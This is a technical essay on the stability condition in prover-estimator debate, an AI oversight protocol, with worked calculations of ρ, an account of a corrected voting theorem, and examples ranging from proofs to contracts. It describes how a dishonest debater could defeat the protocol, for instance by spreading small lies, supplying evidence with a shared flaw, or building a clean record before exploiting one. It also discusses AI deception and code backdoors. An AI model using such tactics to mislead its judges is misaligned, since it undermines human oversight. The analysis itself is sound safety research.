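*Block sensitivity* is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here it is 1, because any two pairs of suites have a suite in common. The fractional version gives each block a weight. For each input, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1, and the fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight. Here each of the three pairs can have weight 1/2, which gives a total of 1.5. Kulkarni and Tal (2013) compare this measure with several older ones in *On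 Fractional Block Sensitivity*.

That total is ρ. To see why, suppose that for each block, Bob gets exactly the subclaims in that block wrong with probability equal to the block's weight times ε. The limit on weights at each input then limits the chance that each subclaim is wrong, and the total weight times ε is the chance that the result is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this correspondence to show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

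Counting separate blocks can badly understate the danger. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) uses a function on graphs for which the two measures are far apart. In a simplified version, none of ten people have met each other, and Bob wants to support the false claim that one of them has met all the others. There is a subclaim for each of the 45 pairs about whether those two have met. To make the claim true, Bob has to change the subclaims for all nine pairs that include some person. Any two such blocks share a pair, so the block sensitivity is 1. But Bob can choose one of the ten people at random and say that this person has met everyone. Each pair then has only a 20% chance of having met, while the false claim has a probability of 100%, so ρ is at least 5.

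To prove that Bob can't do better, we give each pair a weight of 1/9. The result is wrong only if at least nine pairs are wrong, in which case their weights add up to at least 1. If each pair is wrong with probability at most ε, the total weight of the wrong pairs is on average at most 45 × ε/9, or 5ε. So the result is wrong with probability at most 5ε, and ρ is exactly 5. In general, Li and colleagues define these weights as the solution to a second optimization problem, the *dual*, whose optimum always equals the fractional block sensitivity.

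### What ρ is for basic kinds of argument

A conjunction of q true claims has a ρ of q, because Bob can make one randomly chosen claim wrong each time. No rule with q subclaims can have a larger ρ, since the result can't be wrong unless at least one answer is wrong. Every split is therefore stable for some ρ, and the practical question is how large ρ must be. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes interpreted the definition used then as excluding conjunctions altogether. The 2026 definition allows them if ρ is at least q.

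A disjunction with only one true claim has a ρ of 1, because Bob can make the result wrong only by making that claim wrong. If several claims are true, he has to make all of them wrong at once, but he can do this with probability ε while keeping each claim's marginal error at ε. So ρ is still 1, and extra true claims don't lower it.

By the same reasoning, ρ is at least 1 for any step whose answer can change. If Bob gets all the subclaims in a sensitive block wrong together with probability ε, then each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the result is wrong with probability ε.

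A disjunction with no true claims is as fragile as a conjunction, with a ρ of q. This makes a claim that a program has a bug much easier to defend than a claim that it has none. If Alice can name a faulty block, her claim depends only on that block, whereas Bob can move his doubt from one block to another if she says all ten are correct.

For **a majority vote**, ρ depends on the margin. If two thirds of a large number of studies support a drug, Bob has to overturn one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. He can choose that quarter at random each time, so a marginal error of 1/4 is enough for a complete lie, and ρ is 4. For 66 out of 99 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The constant K from doubly-efficient debate was about 2.8 for a vote with this margin, because it assumed that errors in different judgements were independent. For 50 out of 99 papers, K and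 ρ are both 50.

**A unanimous majority** of q claims, with q odd, has a ρ of 2q/(q + 1), because Bob has to get (q + 1)/2 of them wrong. This is 1.5 for three claims, 1.8 for nine and 1.98 for 99. Adding agreeing claims brings ρ closer to 2, which slightly increases fragility in this worst-case sense, even though it greatly reduces the chance of a wrong result when errors are independent.

### What a high ρ costs

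The reward gap between an honest Alice and one who always lies is about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if Bob is large enough to make the error margin η negligible. Detecting a gap of that size during training takes roughly ρᵈ⁺¹ debates.

An argument with nine subclaims per split and four levels of splitting has 6,561 final claims and 820 splits. The table assumes that all 820 splits have the same form.

| Form of every split | ρ | Error per subclaim needed for a complete lie | Debates (ρ⁵) |
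|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of nine true claims | 9 | 11% | 59,049 |
| Majority, 5 of 9 answers on the correct side | 5 | 20% | 3,125 |
| Majority, 6 of 9 | 3 | 33% | 243 |
| Majority, 7 of 9 | 2.33 | 43% | 69 |
| Unanimous majority | 1.8 | 56% | 19 |

The row with six of nine has a ρ of 3 instead of 4 because Bob has to overturn two whole claims out of six, which is a third.

For conjunctions, the protocol does no better than guessing. In an ordinary recursive debate, a Bob who picks subclaims at random finds a single false final claim once in 6,561 debates. The figure of 59,049 is nine times higher because the opening reward is smaller than the first stake by another factor of ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues omit this factor when they informally summarize the number of debates as on the order of ρᵈ.

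The unanimous majorities do better because a false argument of this form must contain many errors. If Alice falsely claims that all nine subclaims are true at every split, at least five of the nine must be false, as must at least five of the nine below each of those, and so on. So at least 625 of the 6,561 final claims, nearly one in ten, are false, whereas a false conjunction may have only one false final claim. Stability therefore excludes arguments that a single hard-to-find error can make false.

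The figures in the last column are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that a reward gap of 1/N is detectable after about N debates. A single payoff can vary by much more than the gap, since the human check has a stake of 1. In the worst case, averaging out that variation takes closer to N² debates, which is about 360 for the unanimous majorities and 3.5 billion for the conjunctions.

Designers choose a single value of ρ for every argument before the debate. If they set it to 9 so that Alice can use conjunctions, her guaranteed reward falls to 1/59,049 even when she argues by unanimous majority. If they set it to 2, she is guaranteed 1/32 when she argues by unanimous majority, but she may earn less if she uses even one conjunction of nine claims anywhere in the tree.

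Better rules could not eliminate most of these queries. Li and colleagues proved that if every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need a number of oracle queries proportional to ρᵈ to tell a true argument from some false one. To be right at least 90% of the time whether the argument is true or false, they need at least 5,249 queries for the conjunctions and at least nine for the unanimous majorities. These bounds hold even if Bob and the judge can see the whole tree and ask Alice for advice. The proof assumes that all the final claims are different questions and that human judgement is a black box.

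### What happens when an argument is unstable

If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, Bob can use the shrinking lie to push her reward below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The protocol then fails to reward a correct answer, even if both debaters know it is correct. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because the soundness bound doesn't depend on stability. Setting ρ too low therefore makes honest arguments fail without making false ones succeed. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, assuming too low a K could let Alice win with a false answer.

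This is a limited kind of safety. On questions with no stable argument, Alice may earn almost nothing whichever answer she gives, so training does little to make her answers true. Developers are protected only if they treat a low average payoff as a warning and don't rely on those answers.

However, Alice needs only one stable argument per question. If she knows both a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters and a set of separate tests that mostly agree, she can use the tests. Training should steer her toward the tests, because Bob can win the debate if she uses the chain.

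## What was wrong with the first stability theorem, and what did the correction change?

In the version of the paper that Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted on 16 June 2025, a theorem made stable arguments look much easier to find. According to the theorem, an honest Alice could make almost any argument stable by collecting enough independent evidence for each basic claim and taking a vote over that evidence. The theorem relied on a definition of stability that was replaced in July 2026. Under the new definition, voting can't repair a fragile argument.

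### The 2025 definition

Both definitions limit how far the combined result can move when Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are slightly wrong. The current definition uses each subclaim's marginal probability. The 2025 definition put the subclaims in order and used *conditional* probabilities: the chance Bob gives each subclaim, given the answers already drawn for the ones before it. A split was *(ε, ρ)-stable* if

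|Bob's conditional probability − the true one| < ε, for every subclaim and all possible earlier answers,

guaranteed that

|P(result is 1) − correct result| < ρ · ε.

Here ε was a fixed tolerance and ρ could be less than 1. The voting theorem had ρ = 1/2, so errors of ten points in the subclaims would shrink to less than five points in the claim above them. This is impossible under the current definition, because ρ is at least 1 for any step whose answer can change.

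*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the definition took this sequential form because of the soundness proof. The proof used online gradient descent, which needed a convex problem, and the researchers made the problem convex by having Bob estimate the subclaims one after another.

### Voting on independent evidence

In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Theorem 8.3 of the 2025 paper applied this idea to arguments.

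The theorem starts from an argument in which each step requires either all of its w inputs to be true or at least one of them. It also assumes that the basic claims at the bottom are *s-supported*, meaning that each claim has s pieces of evidence, and each piece agrees with the truth with probability above 1 − ε/(4n), however the other pieces turn out. Here n is the length of the question. If n is 1,000 and ε is 10%, each piece of evidence must be wrong in fewer than one in 40,000 cases, even when other pieces are wrong.

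Alice then rebuilds the argument:

1. She replaces each input to a step with a majority vote over κ copies of the argument for that input. Each copy uses fresh evidence.
2. She does this at every level, so after d levels each basic claim needs κᵈ pieces of evidence.
3. She presents each step together with its votes as a single split, which therefore has q = wκ subclaims.

With nine copies per vote and four levels, each basic claim needs 6,561 pieces of evidence.

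The votes were there to absorb errors in Bob's probabilities, even though the evidence being voted on was already almost perfect. Suppose that none of the function's ten blocks has a bug and that nine separate tests check each block. A block counts as correct if at least five of its tests succeed, and the function counts as correct if all ten blocks do. All 90 tests would in fact succeed. If Bob gives each test a 90% chance of succeeding, whatever the other tests show, then under his probabilities a given vote comes out wrong 0.09% of the time and the whole function comes out wrong 0.9% of the time. With one test per block instead of a vote, the function would come out wrong 65% of the time.

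According to the theorem, the reward gap is of order 1/n even when the argument has many more steps, nᶜ. Roughly, this is because each step has about (8/ε)ᶜ inputs under the paper's parameters, so nᶜ steps fit into about ln n / ln(8/ε) levels. If the reward shrinks by a factor of 8/ε per level, it is 1/n at the last level. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, training would need on the order of a thousand debates, whereas random guessing needs a million.

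### Errors that occur together

In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the error to the definition of stability. They credit Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as coauthors, with finding and fixing it. The following example is a reconstruction of the difficulty, not the paper's own account.

Bob says that the nine tests of one correct block have a 10% chance of all failing together and a 90% chance of all succeeding. Each test's marginal probability of success is still 90%, but because the errors always occur together, the vote can't cancel them out and is wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.09%.

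Bob can do this for the whole function by picking one of the ten blocks at random and saying that all nine of its tests fail. Each of the 90 tests still has a 90% marginal probability of passing, but the function is broken in every combination he allows. His lie about the function shrinks to ten points at the next level, as it did when Alice listed the ten blocks.

The 2025 definition does not cover this case, because it applies only to distributions whose conditional probabilities are all nearly right. Once one test of a block has failed in the draw, Bob's distribution makes the next test of that block fail with certainty, although it would really succeed. That conditional probability is off by 100 percentage points.

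The 2025 theorem assumed that the pieces of evidence fail independently of each other, but a dishonest Bob doesn't have to lie about each piece independently.

### Why the rules can't simply forbid it

The protocol could require Bob to give each test a separate probability and draw the answers independently. But an honest Bob needs correlated answers when he knows that one block has a bug that makes all nine of its tests fail and doesn't know which block. If he had to treat the tests as independent, his 90% estimates would imply that the function works 99.1% of the time, and a lying Alice could collect almost the entire stake.

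This is unavoidable when the evidence is good. If nine reliable tests check the same block, their results are strongly correlated for anyone who doesn't know whether the block works, because every result depends on whether it does. This is true even if the tests' errors are independent.

Another possible remedy is to carry Bob's conditional probability into the next round so that Alice can attack the 100-point error directly, but this would also hurt an honest Bob. In the obfuscated argument with one bug somewhere in ten blocks, suppose that the protocol draws the blocks' answers one at a time. In one debate out of ten, it draws "correct" for the first nine blocks. Bob then has to give the tenth block a 0% chance of being correct, because the bug must be somewhere. But the protocol drew those answers from Bob's distribution, not from the actual code, and the tenth block is really correct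 nine times out of ten. Alice picks that block, says that 0% is too low, and gains 0.9 on average if a person checks it. Over all debates she gains at least 0.09 this way, although she is lying and doesn't know where the bug is.

With marginal probabilities, Bob enters the next round with a probability of 90% for that block, and Alice gains nothing on average. The soundness argument therefore needs marginals, so the corrected definition requires an honest Alice's argument to withstand every lie that keeps the marginals close to the truth.

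### What voting buys now

The new definition makes it possible to calculate ρ for the rebuilt argument. The calculation below does not appear in the paper. Suppose a conjunction has w true claims and κ true pieces of evidence back each claim, with κ odd. Bob doesn't have to make all κ pieces fail. He picks one claim at random and then a random set of (κ + 1)/2 of its pieces, just enough to lose the vote. The result is always wrong, while each piece is wrong with probability only

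(1/w) · (κ + 1)/(2κ).

So ρ is at least the inverse of this, 2wκ/(κ + 1).

To see that Bob can't do better, give every piece of evidence a weight of 2/(κ + 1). The conjunction can come out wrong only if at least (κ + 1)/2 pieces for the same claim are wrong, and those pieces have a total weight of at least 1. If each piece is wrong with probability at most ε, the wrong pieces have an average total weight of at most 2wκε/(κ + 1). The probability of a wrong result can't exceed that. The value is therefore exact:

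ρ = 2wκ/(κ + 1).

For ten claims, this gives:

| Pieces of evidence per claim (κ) | ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 (the bare conjunction) | 10 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 9 | 18 |
| 99 | 19.8 |

As κ grows, ρ approaches 2w, so voting makes the conjunction up to twice as fragile instead of making it stable. With four levels of splitting, using nine pieces of evidence per claim reduces an honest Alice's guaranteed reward from 1/100,000 to about 1/1,900,000. It also increases the number of subclaims per split from 10 to 90, which raises the factor q · 2^(3q) in Bob's size from about 10.7 billion to about 10⁸³.

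A unanimous vote of nine has a ρ of only 1.8, so votes aren't bad in general. The trouble comes from putting them underneath a conjunction, because the two values of ρ multiply, here to 10 × 1.8 = 18. Presenting the votes as separate splits would not help, because Li and colleagues proved that if every step in a tree of d levels has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the whole tree has at least ρᵈ. To prove this, they first find a small set of subclaims that overturns the top step, then small sets that overturn each of those subclaims, and so on down to the basic claims. Alice has to replace a fragile step with one that can survive some wrong inputs, because adding redundancy below the step leaves it as fragile as before.

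The claimed reward gap also disappears. If an argument of nᶜ steps consists of conjunctions, then wᵈ is about nᶜ and ρ is at least w. The guaranteed reward is then at most about 1/nᶜ, which is no better than guessing. In the example with n = 1,000 and c = 2, the number of debates rises from a thousand to at least a million.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's errors | Conditional on earlier answers | Marginal for each subclaim |
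| Smallest ρ for a step whose answer can change | Below 1 (1/2 in the voting theorem) | 1 |
| Conjunction of w claims, with votes below it | Stable, given enough independent evidence | ρ between w and 2w |
| Reward gap for nᶜ steps joined by conjunctions | About 1/n | At most about 1/nᶜ |
| Where stable arguments come from | Independent evidence | No general theorem |

The revised paper drops the voting theorem and leaves open which problems have stable arguments. Several accounts still describe the old result. The 2025 forum post that introduced the protocol says that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. In its agenda, UK AISI asks which other kinds of independence could still ensure (ε, ρ)-stability, although it also asks whether this is the right notion of stability. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026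 forum post, calls the voting theorem "correct given its hypotheses". This may be true of the theorem taken alone, since the votes do seem to satisfy the old definition, but satisfying that definition no longer guarantees an honest Alice her reward.

### Evidence that only looks independent

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues already acknowledged two weaknesses in relying on independence. First, the protocol cannot check it, because the human-judgement oracle answers single questions and independence concerns whether many answers fail together. Second, safety comes to depend on it. Stability alone matters only for an honest Alice, but if the judge accepts a claim because nine supposedly independent tests support it, a dishonest Alice can supply nine tests that share a flaw.

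The second weakness remains in another form after the correction, because the soundness theorem still depends on a valid combining rule. If all three test suites replace the outside library with the same simplified stand-in, they can all pass while the code fails in production. In that case neither debater has made an error about a subclaim, so the false conclusion doesn't show up in the rewards.

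The forum post on correlated evidence describes a hidden blind spot that makes every piece of evidence fail at once. If this happens 10% of the time, each piece has an ordinary-looking error rate of 10%, and so does the vote, however many pieces Alice adds. A judge who knows only the individual error rates can't rule out a higher error rate for the vote, although the post presents this example as the worst case. If nine pieces always fail five at a time, with the five chosen at random, each piece can still have an error rate of 10% while the vote is wrong 18% of the time.

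Much weaker correlations also matter. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of r, then κ pieces carry about as much information as

κ / (1 + (κ − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.01, 100 pieces are worth about 50, and no number of pieces is worth more than 100. The post suggests estimating r from many past debates with the same prover. The judge could then calculate an upper limit on the vote's failure rate without knowing what causes the correlation. For pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time, an r of 0.01 gives a limit of about 0.6% for a very large vote. This is useful only if the new evidence resembles the old, and a dishonest prover could build up a clean record before exploiting a shared flaw.

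UK AISI expects correlated errors to be common, partly because human judges share biases that persist over time. Asking more people would then repeat the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar problem for research on whether an AI system is aligned. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they have to combine proxies such as honesty evaluations and probes of a model's internal workings. These would be straightforward to combine if they were independent.

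How to establish independence probably depends on the field. If two laboratories used the same contaminated samples, someone can look for that shared flaw, but it is much less clear what would make two philosophical arguments independent. UK AISI asks whether debaters could settle such questions by debating them. Alice would then have to support the claim that her tests are independent, and if she used several further pieces of evidence, the judge would need some reason to think those were independent too.

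## Which natural arguments are stable?

No general theorem guarantees that an honest Alice has a stable argument, so we can only find out whether she has one by examining the kinds of argument people make. For each kind, we need to work out how small Bob can keep his lies about the supporting claims while still lying completely about the conclusion.

The depth of an argument matters as much as the shape of its steps. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that these two trade off. What counts, in her view, is how quickly evidence about who is lying comes in as the debate explores the tree. Multiplying the values of ρ level by level gives one number that covers both. If this total is 50, Bob can support a complete lie with errors of two percentage points on each final claim, and training needs at least about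 50 debates to notice that honesty pays. (The protocol uses the same ρ in every round, but the completeness proof also works if each level has its own value, fixed in advance, and the stakes rise by that value.)

### Arguments in which every part must hold

A mathematical proof is the simplest case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice can repeatedly halve any checkable argument until single steps remain. Each split is a conjunction of two claims, so ρ is 2. A proof of T steps takes log₂ T levels, and multiplying ρ across them gives a total of T. Splitting into tenths gives fewer levels with a ρ of 10 each, and the total is still T.

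A second proof of the same theorem doesn't lower this number. Bob can claim that each proof contains one wrong step, at a random place, and both conclusions then fail together. If one proof has 1,000 steps and the other 5,000, the total for the pair is 1,000, the same as for the shorter proof alone.

"This code has no serious bug" has the same form. If the program has 1,000 functions and all of them must be sound, the total is at least 1,000, and higher if Alice has to argue for each function input by input. The contract with 1,024 clauses has a total of 1,024 when every clause must match the client's instructions.

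### Arguments with room for error

Suppose five witnesses say they saw the defendant at the scene, and the court accepts this as fact if at least three are truthful. If all five are truthful, Bob has to turn three of them into liars to overturn the fact, so each is wrong with probability 3/5 and ρ is 5/3, or about 1.7. If two are already lying, Bob needs only one more liar, and ρ rises to 3.

A conviction usually requires proof of more than one fact. If the charge has four elements, such as the act and the intent, and one witness supports each, ρ is 4. With five truthful witnesses for each element, ρ rises to 4 × 5/3, or about 6.7. By this measure, the extra witnesses make the prosecution's case more fragile. Votes under any conjunction have the same effect.

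Collusion among the witnesses doesn't affect ρ, because Bob can already claim that they all lie together, but it can make the combining rule invalid. If the subclaims are only that each witness gave a consistent account, all five can be true even if the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* warns about this kind of shared blind spot.

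The margin of a scientific consensus determines ρ. If 97 of 100 studies find an effect, Bob has to overturn 47 of them to remove the majority, so ρ is 97/47, or about 2.1. But a study supports the effect only if, say, its randomization, measurements, records and analysis were all sound. Adding a level for these four conditions raises ρ for the whole argument to about 8.

The width of such a vote is also a problem, because Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split. Alice could instead present 81 agreeing studies as nested votes, in groups of three over four levels. This reduces the factor q · 2^(3q) in Bob's size from about 10⁷⁵ to 1,536, but raises the total ρ from 1.98 to 1.5⁴, or about 5. It also makes the vote open to gerrymandering. Two of three votes are enough to win a group at each level, so 2⁴ = 16 supporting studies can be enough to win overall. If Alice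 chose the groups, she could win the vote for a claim that the other 65 studies contradict. The protocol would have to assign studies to groups at random, so that 16 supporters would almost never win.

Plans with back-ups are less stable than an engineer would expect. Suppose a reactor stays cool if any of three pumps works, and each pump needs power, water and an open valve. If all nine parts work, Bob can claim that one random part of every pump has failed, which makes each part wrong with probability 1/3. The total is 3, and it stays at 3 however many pumps the plant adds. If each pump fails independently 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand, but Alice gets no credit for independence under the definition of stability.

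The value of ρ also depends on where the slack lies. A project with twenty necessary stages has a ρ of 20, and adding a backup for every stage leaves it at 20, because Bob can pick one stage and say that both of its options fail. If the project instead succeeds when any twelve of twenty measures work, Bob has to say that nine of them fail, and ρ is 20/9, or about 2.2.

| True conclusion | Total ρ | What sets it |
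|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a proof of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | The number of steps |
| No serious bug in 1,000 functions | At least 1,000 | The number of functions |
| A bug that one test run exposes | 1 | One instance is enough |
| All 1,024 clauses of a contract are sound | 1,024 | The number of clauses |
| An effect found by 97 of 100 studies | About 2 | The margin |
| The same, with four conditions per study | About 8 | The margin and the conditions |
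| A fact with five truthful witnesses | About 1.7 | The margin |
| A charge with four elements, five witnesses each | About 6.7 | Mostly the number of elements |
| Cooling by any of three pumps with three parts each | 3 | The parts per pump |
| Twenty stages, each with a back-up | 20 | The number of stages |

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

The rows about bugs cover opposite answers to the same question, and the claim that a bug exists is much easier to defend. Designers could use this difference by setting ρ to 1, so that the stakes never rise. An honest Alice who can name a real bug, and support it by steps with a ρ of 1, would then be guaranteed a full point, while an Alice who always lies would earn at most the small margin η against a suitable Bob. This would be a very efficient way to train a system to report flaws. On a flawless program with 1,000 functions, though, a lying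 Bob could limit an honest Alice to a score of 0.001. The developer could rely on the bug reports but couldn't conclude from the lack of one that the program is free of bugs, because Alice may have missed something.

Many claims that matter for safety are of this harder kind. "This code contains no backdoor" and "this AI system never deceives its operators" both deny that something exists anywhere in a large space. A conviction is harder to argue for than an acquittal in the same way, because the prosecution has to establish every element of the charge, while the defense needs only one to be missing.

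Some claims that seem to need only one example also require showing that something doesn't exist. To show that clause 612 is harmful, someone has to argue that none of the other 1,023 clauses repairs it. Alice, for example, answered Bob's first objection to clause 612 by pointing to clause 40. It is easier to show that a program crashes, because running it takes all its parts into account at once.

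A weaker claim can be more stable. Instead of saying that a program never fails, Alice could say that it fails on fewer than a given share f of inputs. If it actually fails on none, Bob has to make a share f of the answers wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 1/f. A limit of one in ten gives a ρ of 10, and a limit of one in a million gives a ρ of a million. If the true failure rate is g, the formula becomes

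ρ = (1 − g) / (f − g),

so a program that only just meets the limit is harder still to defend. Alice can therefore defend a claim about ordinary reliability, whereas the price of ruling out a rare catastrophe rises in step with its rarity.

### Two arguments that a number is prime

Primality is also a claim that something is absent, namely a factor, but it has an argument with much more slack than the interval argument, whose total is 8 for the prime 97 and about 10³⁰⁸ for a prime the size of RSA-2048.

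Alice can argue from the Miller–Rabin test instead, which a prime passes for every base and an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of them. The number 97 passes for all 96 bases from 1 to 96, while 91 passes for only 18 of the 90 bases from 1 to 90. Suppose the combining rule counts a number as prime if it passes for more than half of the bases. To make 97 look composite, Bob has to change 48 of the 96 results, so ρ is 2. To make 91 look prime, he has to change 28 of the 72 failures, so ρ is about 2.6.

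For a 617-digit number, nobody can list all the bases, but the protocol could draw nine at random and take the majority result. If the number is prime, all nine pass and ρ is 1.8. If it is composite, the chance that a majority still pass is at most 4.9%. Requiring seven passes out of nine cuts this risk to about 0.13% and raises ρ to 3. Alice must not choose the bases herself, because she could pick ones for which a composite number passes, as 91 does for 9, 10 and 12.

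Each test is still a chain of about two thousand exact squarings. If Bob disputes one of the nine results, Alice can state the value halfway through the chain. After eleven such halvings, a single squaring remains, which a person can check on a computer. Those eleven splits are conjunctions with a ρ of 2. With the vote on top, and ρ set to 2 throughout, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/2¹³, or 1/8,192. That reward is low but usable for training, unlike 1/10³⁰⁸. If the judge lets a computer run each test from start to finish, only the vote remains, and the guarantee rises to 1/4.

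The combining rule depends on the theorem that composite numbers fail the test for most bases, and that theorem needs a proof. In Barnes and Christiano's RSA-2048 example, the honest debater argues that a lemma is true and that it implies the test always identifies composites correctly. Barnes and Christiano add that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. But the proof of this theorem is short and the same for every number, so people have to check it only once.

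Alice needs only one stable argument, so it doesn't matter that the argument from intervals is fragile. The argument from bases is stable because a factor, though it lies in only one of an enormous number of intervals, makes most of the tests fail. An absence claim about code would be equally stable if any serious bug made most test runs fail. Some bugs do, but a backdoor that opens for one password makes almost no test runs fail, by design.

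Encoding a problem as a polynomial, as ordinary interactive proofs do, also makes a flaw show up in many places. Irving brought up this encoding in the 2025 discussion to explain why stability and compactness aren't enough. He wrote that without the further requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim, one could always encode a problem this way and get plenty of independent evidence. That evidence would consist of values that Alice generally can't compute and that a human judge has no opinion about.

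### The objections on the forum

Thomas Kwa, a commenter on the 2025 post, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered with the class of arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step.

The 2026 definition admits such arguments if the designers can run enough debates, so the objection no longer holds as she put it. A proof of 1,000 steps is now acceptable in principle if they can run thousands of debates, but a proof of a billion steps is not. The substance of her objection is now stronger, however, because votes over independent evidence can no longer serve as a reply.

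Barnes's other objection, that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, doesn't depend on either definition. In the honest physics arguments published there, the two sides differed by at most about four points on any final claim. Errors that small can support a complete lie if spread over 25 claims. Training could handle a total of 25, but the judge's accuracy is a problem. Suppose Bob gives a true final claim 96%, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.01 on average if the judge recognizes such claims as true 97% of the time, but loses 0.01 for being honest if he does so only 95% of the time.

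This agrees with Barnes and Christiano's remark that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. It also suggests a practical limit on ρ that doesn't appear in the theorems, because they define truth by the judge's answers. With human judges who err on one claim in twenty, an argument stops being useful once its total is much above 20, however many debates the developers can run.

Another commenter gave an example from a call with Justin Shovelain. The commenter wrote that the probability that the largest human is male changes almost discontinuously when the estimated chance that a random man is larger than a random woman crosses 50%. The probability does change faster than the estimate, but less abruptly than this suggests. Suppose the sizes of four billion men and four billion women follow bell curves of equal spread. If a random man is larger than a random woman 55% of the time,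 the largest person is male about 75% of the time. Near 50%, a change in the first probability changes the second by five to six times as much.

The example fits the 2025 post's informal description, that an argument shouldn't depend too precisely on the probabilities of its subclaims. It doesn't violate either formal definition, because both start from subclaims that are either true or false. "Men tend to be larger than women" is one such subclaim, and an argument that rests on it alone has a ρ of 1. If the argument is bad, the fault is in the combining rule. A more careful Alice would name the largest known man and then argue that no woman is larger. The second half is a claim of absence about four billion people, so the question is still hard for the protocol, but for a different reason.

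### Are fragile arguments worth saving?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by arguing that, when judgements are fuzzy, an argument sensitive to small changes in one subclaim's probability is unreliable anyway. They compare the requirement to sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

This is a good reply when an argument is a long conjunction of uncertain judgements. If a conclusion needs forty judgements to be right, and each is independently right 97.5% of the time, all forty are right only 36% of the time. Someone with no other support for the conclusion shouldn't be confident in it.

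But the stability condition, like the Lipschitz condition, doesn't detect what that check is meant to find. A case that depends on a single witness has a ρ of 1, the best possible value, even though removing that witness destroys the case.

The reply also doesn't cover the experts Barnes and Christiano had in mind, who know more than they can briefly justify to a layperson. If a physicist needs sixty steps to justify a claim to a layperson, her own confidence in it never came from multiplying sixty probabilities. The protocol would still reject her written argument for being fragile, even though its fragility is only weak evidence that she is wrong.

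Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that debaters prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the fuzzier ones. This relies on the hope, which they describe as optimistic, that all relevant problems fall into two classes: those that depend precisely on individual subclaims, such as mathematical proofs, and those that don't, such as scientific knowledge from noisy experiments.

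The mathematical half of this plan is already practical. In 2026, AI systems write Lean proofs of research-level theorems, so a million-step proof can enter a debate as one computer-checked claim and add nothing to the total. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original question.

Proof checkers also help with code, up to a point. If Alice can prove in Lean that a program meets a specification of twelve requirements, the human has to judge twelve requirements instead of 1,000 functions. But the claim that the specification omits nothing important is still a claim of absence, and no proof checker can settle it.

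The contract belongs to neither of the two classes. Its conclusion depends on every clause, as a proof depends on every step, but whether a clause serves the client is a human judgement that nobody can write in Lean. The claim "This AI system never deceives its operators" is similar, since it covers every situation and someone has to recognize deception in each. Sending exact subclaims to a proof checker does not help with conjunctions of fuzzy judgements, and much of what people want to know about safety has that form.

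Experiments could measure how often such questions nevertheless have a stable argument. Pfau suggested a set of test questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge does not. The experimenters can look up the right answer. Showing that Y leads to a valid proof of X doesn't settle the question, because a dishonest debater can offer another correct proof that uses unusual techniques, so the debaters have to argue about which proof an author would find natural or clear.

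Pfau meant these questions as a stand-in for research advice in general, where much depends on taste. He thought it unclear what independent evidence would look like here. An honest debater might point out that the book introduces Y just before X, that the conditions of the two theorems match, and that the known alternatives are longer. If three such considerations all hold and any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5. If all three are needed, ρ is 3, and it grows with each further consideration the judge requires.

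## Can a protocol work with a weaker assumption, or without a second debater?

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy has to fit the one Alice has already chosen, and his size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split. Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of stable arguments that removes the first problem and eases the second. Bob picks subclaims at random instead of estimating probabilities. He would also pick at random in ordinary recursive debate if he couldn't find the flaw, but here he calculates the odds from the combining rule.

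### Random checks with calculated odds

The parties agree beforehand on a combining rule, the number of levels d and a limit ρ.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if the combining rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the claim itself.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at Alice's answers. If it exceeds ρ, she loses at once.
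4. The same calculation gives each subclaim a weight. Bob draws one subclaim, with odds proportional to the weights, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d splits, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Any set of subclaims that could overturn the result has a total weight of at least 1, and the weights of all subclaims sum to at most ρ. If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, correcting her false answers about the subclaims would change the result. Those subclaims therefore weigh at least 1 in total, so Bob draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer. Over d levels, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

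Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be false. Bob draws only from the 66, because the papers she counts as opposed have zero weight, and he draws a false answer at least 26% of the time. He doesn't need to know which answers are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding this from him.

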